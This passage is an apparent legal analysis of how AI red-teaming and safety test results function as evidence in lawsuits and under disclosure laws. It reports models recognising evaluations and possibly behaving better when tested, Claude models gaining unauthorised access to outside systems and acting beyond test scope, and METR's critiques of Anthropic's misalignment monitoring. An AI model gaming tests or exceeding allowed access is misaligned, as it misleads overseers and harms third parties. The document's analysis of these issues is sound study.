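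California's state courts are stricter about employees' statements. They generally require the employee to have had authority to speak for the company on the subject, which often means a senior position. The Raines might therefore have to introduce a junior tester's report as a business record. A California judge would probably admit the recorded scores on that basis but might exclude the tester's opinion that the company should delay the launch.

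### Experts and unfair prejudice

Few jurors will know whether 12 failures in 200 conversations is a bad result, so each side will probably call an expert. Since 2023, Rule 702 has stated explicitly that the party calling an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements. Testimony from an expert who reran the test on the right version of the model, published the method and reported the uncertainty should meet them, but testimony based on trying a few prompts on a newer chatbot probably would not.

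California's state courts apply their own standard for expert testimony, which the *JCCP Sargon Ruling* (2025) describes in the state's social media cases. Judges exclude "clearly invalid and unreliable" opinions but do not settle scientific controversies. Two experts who disagree about how to grade a chatbot's replies could therefore both testify.

An expert can explain a test but usually cannot tell the jury what executives were thinking. In an opioid case against pharmacies, an order published by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023) allowed the state's experts to summarise long technical documents but not to speculate about the defendants' knowledge or motives. In the chatbot case, an expert could say that nine of the 12 failures came late in long conversations and that a competent engineer would have understood the danger. To prove that the release committee understood it, the family would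 need its minutes or testimony from its members.

Finally, the developer might object that the report is unfairly prejudicial. Rule 403 does not exclude evidence merely because it hurts the objecting party. In July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude Meta's internal studies of its platforms' risks, writing that doing so "would effectively disembowel the case". The studies were relevant to whether Meta's public statements were false and whether Meta knew they were. But she accepted that some of the studies might be unfairly prejudicial and let Meta make a narrower request, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026).

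A red-teaming score could mislead a jury that isn't told the testers were trying to make the chatbot fail, but the usual remedy is to explain the score rather than exclude it. If the family reads out only the worst transcripts, Rule 106 lets the developer introduce other parts of the report that the jury should, in fairness, consider with them. A judge might still limit how many disturbing transcripts the family can read aloud.

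### Safety fixes made after an injury

A company might hesitate to make its product safer if a jury could treat the change as an admission of fault. Rule 407 is meant to remove this worry by barring evidence of a later fix when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning.

Suppose that in July, a month after the death, the developer starts ending conversations about suicide at the 50th message. The family could not use the new limit to show that the chatbot was defective in June, but they could use it to prove that such a limit was feasible if the developer disputed this, or sometimes to contradict a witness. A careful defence lawyer would therefore concede that the limit was feasible and argue that it was unnecessary or had drawbacks.

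If the developer had instead postponed the launch from 1 April to 22 April, Rule 407 would not apply, because the delay would have come before the death. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) notes that a 1997 federal amendment clarified that the rule covers only measures taken after the harm. The developer could use the delay to show that it took care, and the family could use it to show that the developer knew about the problem.

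When a product has millions of users, a new safeguard can come after one injury but before another. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after the death of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing. In a suit over a death in 2026, the same controls would have come before the death. A judge handling many such suits together might have to admit evidence of a safeguard in some and exclude it in others.

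Rule 407 usually does not cover tests done after an injury. In Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test the manufacturer ran after a crash. Testing a part does not make anyone safer, so the rule covers only the repairs that follow. Another appeals court, in Maddox v. City of Los Angeles (1986), applied the rule to a police department's internal investigation, so a developer has some authority for objecting. If the developer in the imaginary case retested its chatbot in late June, the results would probably be admissible as evidence of how the model behaved, but they would be weak evidence of what the company knew in April.

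Courts also disagree about whether a later fix must be connected to the injury to be excluded. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two medical device cases. In Chlopek (2007), a woman lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously, and the maker later warned against such use. A federal appeals court excluded the new warning and held that the maker's reason for adding it was irrelevant. In Davol (2021), a trial judge in a hernia mesh case required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. Otherwise, he reasoned, the exclusion rule would have "no logical limit" and might cover a change made ten years later.

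McQuillan favours the second approach, which fits the rule's purpose better because a company that changes a product for unrelated reasons doesn't need Rule 407 as an incentive. The disagreement matters for chatbots because developers update them often. If a developer replaced its model in July to save money, and the new one happened to handle suicidal users better, the family could probably tell the jury about the change under the Davol approach but not under Chlopek.

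State rules can be much less protective. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines might therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to support their design-defect claim, though not their negligence claim. Texas, which has also sued OpenAI, follows the federal wording in *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* but adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect.

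Sometimes the company itself wants the jury to hear about its fixes. In the federal case against Meta, the states asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the company's policy changes since the lawsuit out of the jury phase. She rejected the request as too broad but left the states free to try again.

### Why routine tests are rarely privileged

A developer that wants to withhold the 10 March report altogether will probably claim privilege. In a federal suit based on state law, such as this family's negligence claim, the state's law on attorney-client privilege applies. The basic requirements are similar across the country. The company must prove that the document is a confidential communication with a lawyer, made to get or give legal advice.

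In Upjohn v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees at any level tell their company's lawyers, but does not protect the underlying facts. If the head of safety sent a test report to a lawyer and asked whether the company might be liable, the question would be privileged but the report would not, because testers wrote it to help the company decide whether to launch.

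The second possible protection, for work product, covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. In re Capital One (2020) shows why this protection is hard to claim for work a company would have done anyway. After a hacker stole customers' data, Capital One's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work. The bank gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

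The case for protecting a pre-release test is even weaker, because nobody has yet been injured. A developer could more plausibly claim protection for a test that its lawyers commissioned after the family threatened to sue. Even then, the family might obtain the factual results by showing a substantial need for them and no other practical way to get them, perhaps because the tested version no longer exists.

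Some companies have also argued for a self-critical analysis privilege, which would protect candid internal reviews. In Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises (1992), a case that closely resembles a chatbot suit, an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The appeals court held that the privilege, if it existed at all, did not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. Companies have strong reasons to conduct such reviews even if a court may see them later, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. California's courts cannot create the privilege, because state law reserves that power for the legislature. Several writers have proposed that legislatures create such a privilege for AI testing.

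### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

Recent disputes over Meta's internal safety research show how lawyers' involvement can become an issue. The District of Columbia sued the company in 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers about studies of teenagers. It then demanded the documents back, claiming they were privileged.

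In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled that Meta could not withhold the documents as privileged. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses attorney-client privilege if it uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. According to the order, Meta's lawyers advised researchers to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them, and also gave advice about blocking or redesigning research. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had.

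Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. The federal court reasoned that advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged, but that the versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed.

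Williams counted advice intended to hide what Meta knew as misconduct, while the California courts looked for destroyed or concealed evidence. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argued that Williams's approach could expose ordinary legal advice. For example, lawyers often tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or call something "negligence" in their notes.

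The Chamber has a point about careless language. A lawyer who asks a tester to replace "this model will kill people" with "the model failed 12 of 200 tests" may be making a report more accurate, though asking the tester to delete the failure rate is different. The federal court's solution handles both cases reasonably well because a jury can compare the drafts, but only if the company keeps them. In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's orders. It did not fully endorse them, because Meta had sought an exceptional remedy, available only if the record ruled out her conclusion "clearly and indisputably", as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports.

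In August, Gonzalez Rogers considered whether lawyers' comments on research are legal advice. A former Meta researcher, Jason Sattizahn, was due to testify that the company's lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The judge said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and "not protected", though she found that one disputed document was privileged because it consisted entirely of legal opinion. She also said that even if a lawyer's instruction to revise a report is privileged, a witness may generally describe the original report. She questioned whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

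The judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states later that month, but the dispute over privilege continued in the wider litigation. In September, a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The order did not find that the claims were wrong, but a company that marks too many documents as privileged may make judges sceptical of its legitimate claims too.

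### Disclosure under the EU's new directive

European claimants have usually had much less access to a defendant's documents than American claimants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will narrow the gap for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and lets people claim compensation for injuries without proving negligence. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.

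Under Article 9, a claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court must then be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider protecting trade secrets. A family with a record of their son's conversations could probably make a plausible case and then ask for the developer's records of tests for the same weakness. A request for every test the developer had run would be much less likely to succeed.

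If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. A developer that withheld a bad test result in Europe could therefore have to prove that its chatbot was not defective, which may be hard without showing the court its tests. The family would still have to prove the injury and, unless another presumption applied, that the defect caused it. A US judge can also order a company to produce a document and punish it for refusing, but has more discretion over the penalty.

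Article 10 can also help claimants who receive the records but cannot make sense of them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the injury, a claimant may only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes that it exists, though the defendant can again rebut the presumption.

The directive treats later safety measures differently from Rule 407. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider recalls and other safety interventions, including the manufacturer's own. But it cannot find a product defective merely because the manufacturer later released a better version or an update. So a European court could hear that the developer limited long conversations in July, but would need other evidence that the chatbot was defective in June.

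### Whether to run safety tests through lawyers

Given these rules, a developer might ask its lawyers to commission red-teaming and receive the results. The best argument for doing so is that testers may describe a danger more bluntly if they do not expect a hostile lawyer to read their words to a jury. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe how claimants can use an internal debate about an AI product's design to portray the company as having known that people would rely on the product. The three write as defence lawyers, but the concern is reasonable.

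Lawyers can also spot legal duties that engineers miss, and some investigations are about litigation. In 2021, the highest court in Massachusetts held that privilege and work-product protection covered only some of the communications from an internal investigation at Facebook, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc*.

For routine pre-release tests, though, the disadvantages are much greater. The developer would probably lose the privilege claim, as Capital One did, because it needs the tests to run its business. Even if it won, it would struggle to use the results in its own defence. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the federal court for the Northern District of California noted that a party can lose both privilege and work-product protection by publicly disclosing the information or putting it at issue in the case. A developer that tells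 a jury it tested carefully can hardly refuse to show the tests. If it ran them mainly to prepare for litigation, it may also be unable to introduce the results as business records.

Secrecy can also make the product less safe. Engineers need detailed test results to fix a model, but sharing those results widely weakens the claim that they are confidential legal advice. Cybersecurity has had a similar problem. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting findings and recommendations in writing after a breach. This may protect the company in a lawsuit but also make another breach more likely.

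A developer can get most of the benefit by separating the two kinds of work. After hackers stole payment card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one team investigated the breach for business purposes while another helped the company's lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015, a federal court largely upheld Target's claims that the second team's work was privileged. In the imaginary case, the engineers would keep the 10 March report and could share it with anyone able to fix the chatbot. The lawyers could write a separate, privileged memo on how the report might affect a lawsuit.

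## How much a test result can prove

When a jury sees a test report, the two sides may still dispute whether the result is accurate, whether it predicts how the chatbot treats real users, and what the court should infer from it. In the imaginary case, the tester counted 12 harmful replies in 200 conversations. That count is wrong if the tester misread some of the replies. Even an accurate count predicts little if real users talk to the chatbot differently. And a count that predicts real behaviour well still does not establish whether the chatbot caused a particular death.

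Chance adds more uncertainty. If the 200 conversations were a random sample, 12 failures would fit a true failure rate of about 3% to 10%. Suppose the developer changes the system prompt and then counts six failures in another 200 conversations. Even if the change had no effect, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Rare failures require much larger tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

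### What 1,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 1,000 conversations and finds no failures, and that the tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. If the chatbot failed in 1% of such conversations, testers would expect ten failures. The probability of finding none would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the result practically rules out a 1% failure rate.

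If the chatbot failed in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, however, it would still pass the test without a failure about 90% of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence against that failure rate, which would mean about 10,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

Statisticians express this difference with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. The clean sheet is about 21,000 times more probable if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 than if it is 1 in 100, but only 1.1 times more probable if the true rate is 1 in a million than if it is 1 in 10,000. A ratio close to 1 means the result gives little help in choosing between the two hypotheses.

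To calculate the probability that a hypothesis is true, an expert needs the odds before the test as well as the likelihood ratio. If the expert initially thought a 1% rate was ten times as likely as a rate of 1 in 10,000, the clean result would change those odds to about 2,100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. An expert who was undecided between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would still be almost undecided.

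A developer can avoid the argument about prior odds by reporting an upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 tests with no harmful replies, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate in conversations of this kind is below about 0.3%. "No harmful replies in 1,000 tests" is also true, but a parent might take it to mean that the chatbot never gives them. An attorney general could call that statement a half-truth if the developer knew that its test was too small to detect the failures it expected.

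### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a developer could learn from a test even if everything went well. The "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a limit on the number of tests. For a clean sheet, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Here p is the failure rate that would count as elevated risk, rp is the acceptable rate, and n is the number of independent tests. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. The further Λ₀ falls below 1, the more strongly a result with no failures favours the acceptable rate.

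A developer can use the formula to check, before testing, whether a clean result would mean much. If the developer can run at most 100,000 tests and p is below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence.

How strong the evidence should be depends on the stakes. Kaur's example is a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is safe, they would want a result that shifts those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean tests if the worrying failure rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. A court applying the Hand formula might reason similarly that a more serious harm justifies more testing.

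Kaur also compares a test with no failures to one with a single failure. The table gives the likelihood ratios for the results on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 tests | One failure in 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours 0.5% by a factor of 14 | Favours 0.5% by a factor of 7 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Favours 0.25% by a factor of 3.7 | Favours 0.25% by a factor of 1.8 |
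| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours 0.05% by a factor of 1.3 | Favours 0.1% by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favours 0.005% by a factor of 1.03 | Favours 0.01% by a factor of 1.9 |

With r at 0.5, the clean sheet is stronger evidence than the single failure when p is above about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 tests. Below that rate, the single failure is stronger. Safety tests can therefore provide evidence of safety as well as find problems. But in the first two rows, the single failure also favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. For 520 tests, a single failure both favours the higher rate and is weaker evidence than a clean sheet only when p is in the narrow range from about 0.13% to 0.27%.

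In the abstract, Kaur writes that the clean sheet outweighs "a single reproduced failure", but the calculation is about a failure that testers see once in a batch. Reproducing a failure shows that the model is capable of it, and Kaur accepts that no number of clean results can refute that. In a lawsuit, a family could use one reproducible failure to show that the danger existed and that the developer could have found it. The developer could still use the clean results to argue that the danger was rare, which matters when a jury weighs the cost of a precaution.

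### Why 1,000 tests may be worth far fewer

The calculation for 1,000 tests assumes they are independent, but testers often write a few dozen scenarios and reword each one many times. A chatbot that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how closely the results for versions of the same scenario agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results.

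If the 1,000 tests were 40 scenarios in 25 versions each, with ρ at only 0.1, they would be worth about 294 independent tests. A chatbot that failed 1% of the time would then pass them all about 5% of the time, compared with 0.004% in the original calculation. (Kaur warns that using the corrected number in this way is only an approximation.)

Published documents rarely contain enough information for this correction. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests, and no information about how closely the tests were related. That rate came from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. A claimant who obtained the test log in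 discovery could count the harmful responses.

A clean result also means little if the testers did not try hard enough. To check this, they can run the same red-teaming procedure on a model they know is dangerous. Suppose, using Kaur's invented rates, that the procedure finds a problem in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing in a new model is then nine times more probable if the model is acceptable than if it is dangerous. If the procedure instead finds a problem in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing is only 1.5 times more probable. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable comparison models but almost never report how often their procedures find problems in them.

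A lawyer should also ask what the developer counted as one test. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, adjusting each to the chatbot's previous replies, has carried out one attack. Counting it as 100 tests would make a result with no failures look like much stronger evidence than it is.

A model that recognises tests creates a harder problem, because it may behave better in tests than with real users. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

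Test results could be misleading even if a chatbot detects only some of the tests. Suppose it detects 90% of tests and never fails those, but fails in 1% of real conversations and 1% of the tests it doesn't detect. It would have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and if it detected every test, it would pass them all, however many were run.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved better when they detected an emissions test, but engineers had programmed them to do so. A developer whose model learned to do this in training has not committed that kind of fraud. Its position would be much worse if its researchers had noticed the behavior and it had advertised the test results anyway.

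Automated graders can make a measured failure rate too low or too high. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies, the developer will underestimate the failure rate. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, and only one reply in 10,000 is harmful, about 99% of the replies it flags will be harmless. A developer facing a high failure rate in court may therefore want a person to reread the flagged replies.

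Automated searches of test records can also miss serious events. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

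This result is reassuring but doesn't show how many incidents the search would miss. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic knew about the four when it started the wider search, so finding them was not an independent check. The size of the search is good evidence of effort, which would help Anthropic in a dispute about whether it investigated properly.

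### When the test differs from real use

A large, careful test can still use prompts that differ from those real users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user prompts. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Finding no failures on the test prompts sets no upper limit on failures among real users unless there is some reason to think that the model behaves similarly in both settings.

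The sample of real prompts represented ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble the requests of people who deliberately attack chatbots. That resemblance would help a developer defend how it prepared for attackers, but it wouldn't help much in a suit over a distressed teenager. The dispute over whether OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o in longer conversations is similar.

The tested system may also differ from the one people use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release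 models were off.

The 21% rate does not apply to the public's use of a model with those safeguards. Even under the test conditions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, because there were so few runs. But the result shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and a developer that knew this would have more reason to check that they were working.

Safeguards can also be missing after release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had not noticed, and later disclosed, an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Good test results for a classifier are not evidence about conversations it never screened.

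Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. In court, an expert relying on an old test would have to explain why later changes did not matter. That might be easy if the developer had only changed the chatbot's spelling, but very hard if it had replaced the system prompt.

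### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of how experts can accept a company's conclusion but not its evidence. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. It argued mainly that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

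METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

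But the reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would give reassuring results whether or not a model was dangerous, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, however many tests Anthropic ran. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

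The argument from limited capabilities is reasonable, but it weakens as models improve. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if nobody understands its goals. Once a model can carry out such a plan, the developer needs good evidence about how it will behave. A favourable review of the July models would therefore do little to defend a much more capable successor.

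The review has its own limits. METR called it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions. In a lawsuit, Anthropic would probably quote the conclusion that the risk was low and a claimant would quote the criticism of the evidence, and a jury should hear both.

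METR made a similar distinction in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

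In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on the weeks in which the public had used the model without a major incident.

An accident-free record after release, or an outside reviewer's later agreement with the developer, helps show that a model was safe. It doesn't show that the developer had good reason to think so at launch, which is what matters in a negligence case. A company that tests a model poorly and has no accidents has been lucky, and its testing was still inadequate even if a reviewer later reaches the same conclusion.

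More access doesn't always remove the uncertainty. In November, METR published two reviews based on much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because of the redactions, outside readers cannot check METR's reasoning. In a lawsuit, experts for both sides might be able to read the redacted evidence under a protective order.

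### How test evidence would fare as expert testimony

Federal judges often use the factors in Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993) to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury. They ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

An expert who ran 1,000 test conversations could do well on these factors, because another expert could repeat the test, people could check a sample of the automated grades, and the statistics are uncontroversial. Kaur says that the mathematics behind the evidential ceiling is elementary and that the result for tests with no failures dates from 1983, which would make the ceiling easier to defend in court. The failure rates that Kaur assumes for current models are less well supported, so an expert would need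 better evidence for them.

A court would find it much harder to admit an expert's opinion that a model has no hidden misalignment. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure whether more capable models would try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. An expert who relied on those tests would struggle to give an error rate or point to an accepted standard.

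In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert could probably testify that 1,000 independent tests without a failure make a failure rate above 0.3% unlikely in similar conversations. If the expert then concluded that the chatbot was safe for 100 million people, the judge would have good reason to exclude that opinion.

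Whoever calls an expert must show that the testimony is reliable. Because the science is weak, the developer and the claimant may each be unable to present an expert on whether the model was aligned. An expert who says only that the developer's tests were too small or too easy to detect the danger has less to prove. Judges also leave many ordinary weaknesses, such as a modest sample, for the other side to raise in cross-examination.

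### What a flawed test can prove about belief

A test can be too unreliable to prove that a chatbot was dangerous and still be good evidence of what the developer believed. Suppose an expert rereads the 12 failures in the imaginary case and finds that the grader was wrong about eight of them, so the true count was four, or 2%. The minutes of 17 March would still show that the release committee believed the figure was 6% when it voted to launch. The family could use the report to prove that belief without proving that the figure was right, though the belief alone would not win the case.

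The developer might reply that its staff never trusted the grader. An email from 12 March saying the grader was too strict would support this. If the first doubts appear in an expert's report two years later, the report shows that the test was wrong but does not change what the committee thought in March. This argument would be harder to make if the developer had quoted the same grader's results in its system card, because it would be attacking a method it had asked the public to trust.

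A flawed test can also help a developer. If the chatbot passed and the committee honestly believed the result, a plaintiff would struggle to show that the company consciously disregarded the danger, so punitive damages would be unlikely. The company could still be negligent if a careful developer would have noticed that the 1,000 tests covered only 40 scenarios, or that the grader missed obvious failures. If a researcher had told the committee that the model seemed to recognise the tests, the company would have a harder time persuading a jury that it honestly relied on the result.

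Criticism from outsiders can have the same effect. If someone sued Anthropic over a later incident that its tests had failed to predict, METR's October review would be evidence that METR had warned the company about its methods. Anthropic had read the review and given METR feedback before it was published on 20 October, so the warning would date from before publication.

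## Laws that require test results to be disclosed

Claimants have obtained most of the test records described so far through discovery, or because a developer chose to publish them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose some results even if no one has sued. These laws deal with catastrophes rather than harm to individual users, and under them developers often give the most sensitive information to officials in confidence. A regulator may therefore see a test result long before an injured person can use it.

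### Who must disclose what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Because the definition depends on the amount of computation used in training rather than on what a model can do, a dangerous model trained with fewer operations could fall outside the law.

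A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

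A developer must publish a report only when it makes a new model available to others for use, which does not include giving it to outside testers. It can therefore use the model internally for months without publishing a report. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must also tell that office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The public cannot obtain the summaries or incident reports through a public records request.

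Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it is very similar to California's law, partly because of an amendment the governor signed in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

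New York is stricter about timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one did, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. If its engineers had strong evidence on Monday but its managers did not agree and file a report until Friday, an email from Monday could show that the report was late.

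Illinois's governor signed a third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same definitions and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

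Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a step from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's disclosure rules, not whether the model is safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer must test such a model, including by red-teaming, and keep the results in technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request.

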